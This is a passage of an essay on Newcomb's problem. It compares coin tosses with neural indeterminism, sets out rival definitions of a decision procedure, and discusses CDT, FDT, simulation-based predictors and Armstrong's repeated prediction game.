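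Ben might meet that condition, since there are serious arguments for taking one box and for taking two. But Anna has the same arguments. She decided which side of the coin would stand for which option, and was prepared to act on either. If good reasons on both sides let Ben take responsibility for whatever he does, they seem to let Anna do so too.

Kearns and Mele discuss an objection to Kane called the "problem of present luck", which is that an undetermined decision could have gone differently even if everything before it had been the same. *Lemos on the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection* is about a version of this problem for people who think that minds are wholly physical. If a chancy physical event in the brain settles what a person does, and she has no control over that event, her act seems to be a matter of luck. The philosopher John Lemos thinks Kane can escape this objection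 by borrowing principles from compatibilists, who hold that free will and determinism can both be true, but the paper argues that the problem remains. If so, the event in Ben's neuron is no more under his control than the coin is under Anna's.

Other philosophers are more hopeful. In *Rolling Back the Luck Problem for Libertarianism*, Cogley (2015) accepts that the replays would sometimes end differently but denies that this necessarily impairs the agent's control. *Why there are no good arguments for determinism* makes the stronger claim that if a torn decision is undetermined in the right way, it is automatically non-random in the way free will requires, so the remaining question is whether any human decisions are like that.

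Suppose that some are, and that Ben's is one of them. He would then be the author of his act in a way that Anna isn't. But someone with the implanted generator is no more the author of its results than Anna is of her coin's. So the distinction would be between undetermined choices of a special kind and all other randomizers, including those inside the head.

Anna may even have an advantage over some waverers, because she knows exactly when chance enters her decision and what each result will lead to. *Self-Forming Actions, Snap Decisions, and Indeterminism* argues that undetermined choices can happen without our noticing, and that this lack of awareness undermines our control over them more than the indeterminism does.

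The larger difficulty is that authorship doesn't affect the payoffs. In Newcomb's problem, the player's winnings depend on what she takes and what the predictor expected, regardless of who or what was the source of the act. Authorship might matter to the predictor if it meant that Ben's choice expressed his character, which the predictor could read. But then Ben's odds wouldn't be even from the predictor's point of view, and the relevant difference would be one of foresight. Authorship may be a good reason to praise or blame Ben and Anna differently, but not to expect them to fare differently when the predictor knows as much about one as about the other.

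### Does a coin have chances that a brain lacks?

One could argue that a coin's even odds are a fact about the world, while Ben's only reflect what his friend doesn't know. This argument is most plausible for a quantum coin, if quantum events are truly random and the noise in a brain averages out before affecting a choice.

The reverse may be closer to the truth for the ordinary coin in Anna's hand. In *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, Albrecht and Phillips (2012) argue that every practical use of probability ultimately depends on quantum events, and they trace the chance in a coin toss to the tosser's nervous system.

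They begin with colliding balls. Each collision magnifies any uncertainty about a ball's path, so a tiny quantum uncertainty eventually determines what the ball hits next. They estimate that this takes about 25 collisions for bumper cars, 8 for billiard balls, and less than 1 for water molecules at body temperature. Thermal noise in a cell would then be quantum noise too, and the two kinds of neuron in the series would be the same kind.

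Next, they argue that this noise reaches the coin. The random opening and closing of channels in nerve cells makes the timing of their signals uncertain by about a millisecond. If the hand moves upwards at speed v_h and the flip adds speed v_f, the uncertainty in the launch changes the time in the air by

1 ms × v_h / (v_h + v_f)

With both speeds at 5 metres per second, that is half a millisecond. A similar uncertainty in the catch raises the total to about 0.7 milliseconds. They assume the coin is a centimetre across and calculate that it spins about 640 times a second, so the number of turns is uncertain by nearly half a turn, enough to change heads into tails.

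Albrecht and Phillips call this a plausibility argument and say they have surely left out important factors. The speed and spin they assume are high, which favours their conclusion. A coin launched at a combined 10 metres per second would rise about 5 metres, and 640 turns a second is sixteen times the spin in the earlier example of an ordinary toss. At 40 turns a second, the same timing error would shift the coin by less than a thirtieth of a turn and change the result of only about 6 per cent of tosses. Noise in the nerves also affects how hard the thumb pushes, which may matter more, but they don't estimate this effect.

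Still, if they are right about where the chance comes from, a tossed coin has objective chances only because a brain does. Someone who thinks neural noise never amounts to objective chance would need another source for the chance in Anna's toss.

They treat arbitrary rules in the same way. The physicist Sean Carroll had suggested a bet on the millionth digit of π as an example of probability without quantum events, since the digit is already fixed. They reply that such a bet is fair because nobody picked the digit with its value in mind, and that picking it involves somebody's neurons or a device such as a roulette wheel. The sum in the phone-number rule is also fixed, so any chance must enter when Anna thinks of the rule.

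Furlong (2017) notes in *Libertarianism, the Rollback Argument, and the Objective Probability of Free Choices* that philosophers widely assume that a free, undetermined choice has an objective probability before it happens. A libertarian could also deny that brains have objective chances by rejecting this assumption. Ben's choice would then be open but have no objective probability, whether 50 per cent or any other.

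This would be a difference in kind. A distribution predictor could learn the odds of Anna's toss, but Ben's choice would have no odds to learn, and a rule such as Aaronson's, which fills the box with a probability equal to the player's own, couldn't be applied to him. However, this doesn't support the usual stories, in which the predictor foresees the waverer and not the coin, because it makes Ben harder to predict than Anna. It also groups the implanted generator with the coin. And it is hard to see how anyone could tell a choice that has no probability from one whose probability nobody knows.

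### Where is the line?

*Newcomb's paradox needs a demon* (2026) raises the question of where the line between coin tosses and brains is if both are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences can grow until they change the result.

One possible reason is that coins and brains may be chaotic to different degrees. In the ideal toss described earlier, a launch that is 1 per cent faster produces 1 per cent more turns, so the error grows only in proportion to the length of the flight. With the billiard balls, each collision multiplies the error by about 70. If errors in a finely balanced brain compound like that, the brain is harder to predict than the coin over any long period. This could be a real difference between some coins and some brains, but it would count against treating Ben as the more predictable of the two.

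The series from the coin to the neuron gives no better answer. If the reason for treating coins and brains differently is visibility, the treatment should change between the coin and the phone. If the reason is objective chance, the treatment may change there and again between the implant and the neuron, so the coin and the neuron could be treated alike. If the reason is foresight or the match between copies, the treatment could change anywhere, depending on who knows the stored value or whether two agents share it. None of these reasons requires a change when the surgeon moves the generator from the phone to the skull, unless the move also changes what somebody can see or scan.

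Kane's theory distinguishes undetermined self-forming actions from actions that a person's character determines, but this line is also hard to draw. *Self-Forming Actions, Non-Self-Forming Actions, and Indeterminism* argues that, given Kane's own view of the brain, all choices are undetermined. If that is right, we can't use indeterminism to put Ben's choice in a special class.

A participant in the forum discussion of lapses proposed a proportional payment, like the one described earlier, for brains so sensitive to quantum noise that they take one box in some branches of the many-worlds picture and both boxes in the rest. The payment would depend on the share of branches in which the brain one-boxes, so a brain that one-boxes in 99 per cent of them would find $990,000. Somebody who tosses a fair quantum coin would find $500,000, and so would somebody whose neurons produced the same even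 split.

Another participant asked what the quantum story added, since if the predictor can't foresee the lapse, it makes no difference why he can't. One participant reasoned from the chances and the other from the predictor's ignorance, but on both approaches the location of the noise doesn't matter. That seems right to the extent that the predictor's rule depends only on those two things.

The defender can reply that two things can differ without a sharp line between them, as day and night do. But the light fades between noon and midnight. Between the phone and the implant, we can keep the odds, the predictor's knowledge and everything an onlooker sees exactly the same, so there is no comparable change.

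A better defence is to treat "coin" and "brain" as shorthand for what the predictor knows. In most of these stories, the predictor has studied the player's mind and has no information about the coin, so an author can reasonably say that the predictor foresees one and not the other. This is as legitimate as Ahmed's stipulations about Death. But a reader misapplies the shorthand by assuming that the predictor can foresee how Ben's wavering will end simply because it happens in Ben's head.

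## What belongs to the decision procedure?

One could still object that wavering is part of how Ben decides, while Anna only consults her coin, so a predictor who models how people decide would include the wavering and leave out the coin. That depends on what counts as a decision procedure, a person's own way of getting from a situation to an act. Writers on Newcomb's problem use at least four definitions, which differ on whether the randomness is part of the procedure.

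To compare them, give Anna a gadget that displays a random number *r* between 0 and 1. She takes one box if *r* is below 0.5 and both boxes otherwise. Her act is then

act = f(situation, r)

where *f* is her rule. The same formula describes Ben if *r* measures the noise in one of his neurons and low noise tips him towards one box.

Suppose the predictor knows *f* but can't foresee *r*, so he draws his own random number. He gets 0.7, predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. Anna's gadget then shows 0.3, so she takes only the opaque box and finds it empty. Was he wrong about her?

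### Four answers

On the rule view, Anna's decision procedure is *f* alone, and *r* is an input from the world, like the sight of the boxes. Since *f* is deterministic, the predictor could get it exactly right, and he did. His mistake was about the gadget. Anna was free to choose which act each value of *r* would lead to.

On the odds view, the procedure maps a situation to probabilities, here one half for each act. The predictor was right about these probabilities too, and no single act could have proved it wrong. Anna was free to choose her odds but nothing more specific. Someone who one-boxes when *r* is 0.5 or more would always do the opposite of Anna if they both watched the same gadget. The two have the same procedure on the odds view but different ones on the rule view.

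On the process view, the procedure is everything physical that leads up to the act, including noise. Anna was free to take one box or two. The predictor expected her to take two and she took one, so he was wrong. Neal measures a predictor's accuracy this way, by whether the prediction matches the act. According to *Ordinary and unordinary decision theory*, a forum post, Newcomb's problem is then impossible if the player can observe a true source of randomness and the predictor can't. The post mentions restating the problem with mixed strategies, which amounts to switching from the process view to the odds view.

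On the algorithm view, which FDT adopts, the procedure is a mathematical function that several physical systems can compute. The predictor computed Anna's function with 0.7 as the input, she computed it with 0.3, and both got the correct output for their inputs. She was free to choose the function's output for each input, and her choice applied to the predictor's copy as well as to her. *Notes on Can you control the past*, another forum post, goes further and denies that there is any additional fact about which copy of an algorithm is really you.

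| Decision procedure | What did he predict? | Was he right? | What was Anna free to choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule *f* | One box if *r* is below 0.5 | Yes | Which values of *r* lead to one box |
| A rule that outputs odds | Even odds | Yes | Her odds |
| The whole physical process | Both boxes | No | One box or both |
| The abstract algorithm | The output of *f* for *r* = 0.7 | Yes, for that input | The outputs of *f*, wherever it runs |

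Anna ends up a million dollars short on every view. None of the four definitions mentions whether the randomness comes from inside or outside the skull, and each gives the same answers for Ben as for Anna. A writer can claim that the predictor ought to foresee how Ben's wavering ends but not what Anna's gadget shows only by applying the process view to Ben and the rule view or the odds view to Anna.

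FDT alone doesn't settle whether *r* is an input. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that an FDT agent doesn't imagine that her decision function could give different outputs for the same input on different days. If *r* is an input, the function always gives the same output for the same input. If the situation is the only input, the function has to output probabilities, because the same situation sometimes leads to taking one box and sometimes to taking two.

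*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post that tries to make FDT usable without a general theory of algorithms, counts two procedures as the same if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one turns it into the other. For example, a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where an ordinary one doesn't matches the ordinary one. Relabelling *r* as 1 − *r* turns Anna's rule into the opposite rule, except at the borderline value 0.5. So the two people who always do opposite things given the same gadget reading match by this test, but only if the comparison also swaps high readings for low ones. A predictor who overlooked the swap would be wrong about every act.

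### Where does the choice begin and end?

The formula leaves open what Anna's options are before she looks at the gadget. Schwarz (2020) proposes that an option should contain no information the agent is unsure of, and that the options should distinguish all the available acts. "Take one box" seems to fail the first requirement, because Anna plans to follow the gadget and doesn't know what it will show. "Follow the gadget" meets the first requirement but seems to fail the second, because it covers both acts. Schwarz thinks such requirements conflict often enough that no existing account of options works, and suggests that agents choose among "virtual" propositions instead.

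It helps that Anna acts in two stages. She can choose a rule before she looks and a box afterward. Ben has no second stage, because he never gets a reading to obey or ignore. Anna wouldn't have a second stage either if the gadget moved her hand directly.

The noise can also come in after she has chosen. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe Dorothea, who must decide whether to cooperate with her twin after taking a drug that has a 20 per cent chance of making her choose at random. If she would otherwise cooperate with probability *p*, she now does so with probability

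0.8p + 0.1

Someone who firmly resolves to cooperate therefore does so 90 per cent of the time. On the process view, Dorothea's probability of cooperating has to be between 10 and 90 per cent. Cooper and colleagues let her choose *p* freely and add the drug's effect afterward. This description seems more useful for giving advice, since she can control *p* but not the drug. It would be equally useful if the 20 per cent came from her own neurons.

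There is a similar dispute about when a decision starts. Neal reports that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn regards the decision as made before the prediction, even if the participant hasn't yet thought about the question, because thinking about it only reveals a view she already had. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different one. The gadget also raises a difficulty for Spohn. Anna's rule might have been latent in her when the predictor examined her, but her act wasn't, because there was no *r* yet. Spohn's position is therefore easier to defend on the rule view than on the process view.

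### Choosing whether to consult the gadget

When someone asked how often an agent would be without an unpredictable randomizer, Oesterheld replied that even an agent who always has access to noise from radioactive decay chooses deterministically whether to consult it. A predictor can therefore foresee that choice and punish her for it.

To see the point, split Anna's procedure into two steps. The first is

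c(situation) = "one box", "both boxes" or "consult the gadget"

She applies *f* only if the result is "consult the gadget". *c* does not contain *r*, so the seller in the Adversarial Offer can penalize a buyer for randomizing even if the seller cannot foresee how the randomization will turn out.

Suppose Anna uses the gadget to decide whether to use the gadget. She looks at it once. If the number is below 0.5, she takes one box, and otherwise she looks again and applies her usual rule to the new number. She now one-boxes with probability ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, the same probability as one look with a threshold of 0.75. However many looks she adds, they combine into a single probability of one-boxing. She always decides to take the first look before any reading can influence her, so the regress stops at that first step.

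Oesterheld's point assumes that noise enters the decision only when the agent calls for it. This is true of a separate randomizing device. But noise in Ben's neurons may affect every step, including whether he keeps wavering, and in that case the first step is c(situation, r) and isn't deterministic. This may not matter much for the predictor. If the noise makes Ben stop wavering and settle the question by argument one time in a thousand, a predictor who expects him to waver is right the other 999 times.

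The assumption also doesn't separate coins from brains. Anna might have to press a switch to use a generator implanted in her skull, and a flickering screen in front of her could sway her without her consulting it.

### Turning a method into an act

Punishing someone for consulting a gadget looks like punishing a method of choosing, and many decision theorists consider such problems unfair. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Fair problem class*, calls a problem fair if the payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies, not directly on their algorithms. In his example of an unfair problem, an agent gets $10 if it chooses X because X comes before Y in the alphabet, but nothing if it chooses X for any other reason, such as wanting the money.

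Yudkowsky and Soares defend this distinction by arguing that it is much harder to deny that people have a say in their acts than to deny that they have a say in their decision procedures.

Whether a penalty for using the gadget is fair in this sense depends on how we define the procedure. On the rule view, "one box if *r* is below 0.5" is a policy, a plan for responding to inputs, so payoffs may depend on it. On the odds view, the agent chose even odds. On the process view, consulting the gadget is part of how Anna reaches her act, and the penalty looks as unfair as paying people to decide by the alphabet.

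Suppose a problem rewards an agent for doing X by method P. We can remove the unfairness by rewriting the problem so that "P and X" counts as a single act. In the alphabet problem, the acts become "choose X by the alphabet", "choose X for the money" and "choose Y". The payoffs now depend only on the act, so the new problem is fair by definition, and an agent who wants $10 should choose X by the alphabet.

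But she would be using the alphabet because it pays. She can do that if the problem requires only that she take whichever option comes first alphabetically. If it requires that nothing except the alphabet motivate her, she can't, and the new act isn't available to her. So the move works for methods that a person can carry out on purpose, which usually include tossing a coin. It fails for methods that must not have a purpose behind them, such as wavering because you can't decide. Someone might waver on purpose without being detected, but that wouldn't meet the requirement.

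As with the exam that penalized crossings-out, rewriting the problem leaves a new method outside it, the one the agent uses to choose "P and X". If the problem rewards only agents who choose "P and X" by method Q, we can rewrite it again with "Q and P and X" as the act. This process eventually ends, because any problem that can be written out in full rewards only finitely many layers of method. Once all of them are part of the act, any remaining method makes no difference to what the agent gets.

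Coins add a complication because if Anna chooses to toss the coin, chance determines whether she takes one box or both, so she can't also choose to take one box. Under Nozick's ban on randomizing, the rewritten problem therefore has three options: take one box, take both, or toss.

### Newcomb's problem for one player

So far the predictor has been a second person who models Anna's procedure from outside. *How to formalize predictors* describes a way to remove him from the problem if he is a sampling predictor, who draws one act at random with the same probabilities as Anna.

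The method depends on what game theorists call an information set, a group of decision points that a player can't tell apart, so she has to use the same strategy at all of them. Wherever the predictor would have drawn a forecast, we add a decision point to Anna's information set and let her make the choice herself.

In Newcomb's problem, this means that Anna chooses twice. Her first choice decides what goes into the opaque box. She then forgets having made it, and her second choice decides what she takes home. At each point she sees the same two boxes and doesn't know whether this is the first choice or the second. Her position is like that of the absent-minded driver, who can't tell one barn from the other. If she one-boxes with probability *p* each time, four things can happen:

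| First choice | Second choice | Probability | Anna gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | p² | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | p(1 − p) | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | (1 − p)p | $0 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | (1 − p)² | $1,000 |

If she settles on a definite act, she must do the same thing at both points, so only the top and bottom rows are possible and she should take one box. If she randomizes, her average is the same as it was against the sampling predictor, so p = 1 is still best. Nobody in this game foresees anything, and no choice affects the past.

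The game also makes it clear where to draw the line between Anna and her surroundings. At both decision points *f* is the same, but *r* may differ because chance supplies a new value each time. A comment on the post notes that an outcome predictor can also be removed, with a different change to the game. One way is to draw *r* once, at the start, and show Anna the same number at both points. The two middle rows then have probability zero, whatever her odds.

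The post applies the method to a version of the problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the big box only if he expects Anna to take one box when she sees both full. So the added decision point belongs with "seeing both boxes full". Let *q* be the probability that she one-boxes when she sees that. If her first choice is to take both, the big box will be empty at the second point, she will see that it is, and she will take the $1,000. Her average is

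q × (1,000,000q + 1,001,000(1 − q)) + (1 − q) × 1,000 = 1,000 + 1,000,000q − 1,000q²

This rises all the way to q = 1, so her best plan is to leave $1,000 that she can see on the table.

All of this requires that Anna can't tell the two points apart. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* considers an agent who can detect whether she is in a simulation. Her best policy is to take one box in the simulation and both boxes outside it, which pays $1,001,000. The random number itself could reveal the simulation, for instance if the real gadget shows ten digits and the simulated one shows only four. If *r* is one of her inputs, she can use its length as well as its value.

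### CDT in the one-player game

Neal found that if there is one accurate simulation and a follower of CDT thinks she is equally likely to be at either point, one-boxing has an expected payoff $499,500 higher than two-boxing. Cooper and colleagues ask how far this reasoning extends.

The argument starts with a predictor who is right 75 per cent of the time. Suppose he tosses a coin. On heads, he fills the box or leaves it empty at random. On tails, he simulates Anna and fills the box only if the simulated Anna one-boxes. One-boxing is then worth $750,000 on average and two-boxing $251,000, a difference of $499,000.

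When Anna faces the boxes, how likely is it that she is the simulation? Philosophers disagree about such questions. One answer gives heads and tails half each and then divides the tails half between the real Anna and the simulated one, so the probability is ¼. The other gives equal weight to each of the three Annas she might be (the real one after heads, the real one after tails, and the simulation), so it is ⅓. Under CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is:

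At ¼: ¼ × 1,000,000 − ¾ × 1,000 = $249,250

At ⅓: ⅓ × 1,000,000 − ⅔ × 1,000 = about $332,667

Either way, she should take one box. The second figure also matches the policy comparison exactly, because there are 1.5 decision points on average and 1.5 times the unrounded figure is $499,000. Cooper and colleagues use a generalized form of this second answer. They draw on an earlier proof that, with it, CDT always permits the best overall policy as long as the predictions come from exact copies.

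Some links between an agent and her predictor are more complicated but still come down to simulations. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p* and her indecisive twin does so with probability

1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

then Dorothea can picture the twin as running three simulations of her, following the majority five times in six and doing the opposite otherwise. Cooper and colleagues show that an exact model of this kind exists only for certain polynomials, and that simulations can get as close as you like to any link without jumps.

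A fixed number of simulations can't reproduce a distribution predictor who fills the box whenever *p* exceeds one half, because that predictor's behavior jumps at one half. For some problems with such jumps, according to Cooper and colleagues, no reasonable belief about which copy Anna might be will make CDT always permit the best policy. The conversion to one player therefore works for a predictor who runs Anna's procedure, but not for every predictor who measures her odds.

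### The cost of drawing the line in the wrong place

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, devised a repeated game that shows what can happen to an agent who is mistaken about her own randomness. In each round she can choose "zero", choose "one" or leave. If she chooses a number, a predictor tries to forecast it. If his forecast differs from her choice, she gains 3 and the game ends. If it matches, she loses 1 and plays again. If she leaves, she gains nothing.

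Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent is a computer program that chooses with a pseudorandom generator. She believes that nobody can foresee its output, but the predictor has the stored value. She values a round at

½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = 1

so she plays, loses 1, values the next round at 1 again, and keeps losing for as long as she keeps that belief. She has treated the generator as part of a world the predictor can't see, when in fact he has modelled it along with the rest of her.

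An agent can also make the opposite mistake and wrongly think the predictor can foresee her generator. She then leaves at once and gives up the value of playing, which is 2 on average. If the generator is unpredictable and she plays until she wins, the average value *V* satisfies V = ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1 + V), which gives V = 2.

An agent with even a little doubt can find out which case she is in. Suppose she starts 99 per cent sure that her numbers are unpredictable and assigns the other 1 per cent to facing a perfect predictor. A loss has a probability of one half if her numbers are unpredictable and is certain against a perfect predictor, so each loss halves the odds in favor of her belief. After six losses she is still 61 per cent sure and should keep playing. After seven she is 44 per cent sure, another round has a negative value, and she should leave with a total loss of 7.

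Armstrong was criticizing CDT, and he pointed out that someone who follows it can get stuck without any false belief about randomness. Like the buyer in the Adversarial Offer, she assumes her choice doesn't affect the forecast, so at least one of the numbers always looks worth choosing.

Armstrong concludes that such an agent can never learn that the predictor is good at predicting *her*, although she can easily learn that he is good at predicting others. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* makes the same claim in an appendix. The claim seems too strong, because the agent in Damascus follows CDT and knows that Death predicts her. After a hundred losses, a follower of CDT can expect to lose the next round too, but she can't use that expectation when she evaluates "zero" and "one".

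### Learning where the arrows go

Armstrong's remedy is a modified form of CDT that he calls ACDT, for "(a)causal decision theory". A standard way of applying CDT uses a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The agent deletes every arrow that leads into her decision and asks what would follow from each act. An ACDT agent also considers adding arrows that lead from her decision to other parts of the diagram, including events in the past. She doesn't have to believe that these arrows stand for causes. She works out which diagram best predicts what she has observed, and then applies CDT as if that diagram were correct.

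In the repeated game, she compares two diagrams, one with an arrow from her choice to the forecast and one without. After a few rounds in which the forecast always matches her choice, the diagram with the arrow predicts better. According to that diagram, the forecast will match whether she chooses "zero" or "one", and she will lose 1 either way. She would lose nothing by leaving, so she leaves.

Armstrong admits that the method is inelegant and slow. In the termite problem, an ACDT agent might pay the blackmailer until she has seen enough letters to learn that paying isn't correlated with having fewer termites. She can learn from what happens to similar agents, but only after she has discovered that their experience applies to her. If she has nobody to learn from, the method won't help her against Death, because she meets him only once.

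The choice among the four definitions also affects what an ACDT agent learns. Suppose she plays Newcomb's problem many times against a sampling predictor, and explores by taking one box half the time at random. The predictor makes his own independent draw, so the box is full half the time whether she takes one box or both. She finds no link in her records between her act and the contents. She therefore deletes the arrow and starts taking both boxes every time, and her average payoff falls from $500,500 to $1,000.

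The agent would have found the link if she had varied her odds of one-boxing and recorded them, because the box is full more often in periods when those odds are higher. To solve a different puzzle, Armstrong suggests attaching the extra arrows to the agent's policy or code instead of her act. The agent seems to need the same change when she faces a sampling predictor.

Anyone who tests a predictor from outside can make the same mistake. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* recommends checking a predictor's claims with randomized trials, to rule out that he relies on something superficial such as a gene. Suppose the investigators toss a coin for each participant after the predictor has examined her, and use the result to tell her which act to perform. A predictor who reads people's deliberations very well but can't foresee coin tosses will be right half the time and look like a fraud.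 If they toss the coin before the examination and she resolves to obey it, he can find the result in her memory and may be right every time.
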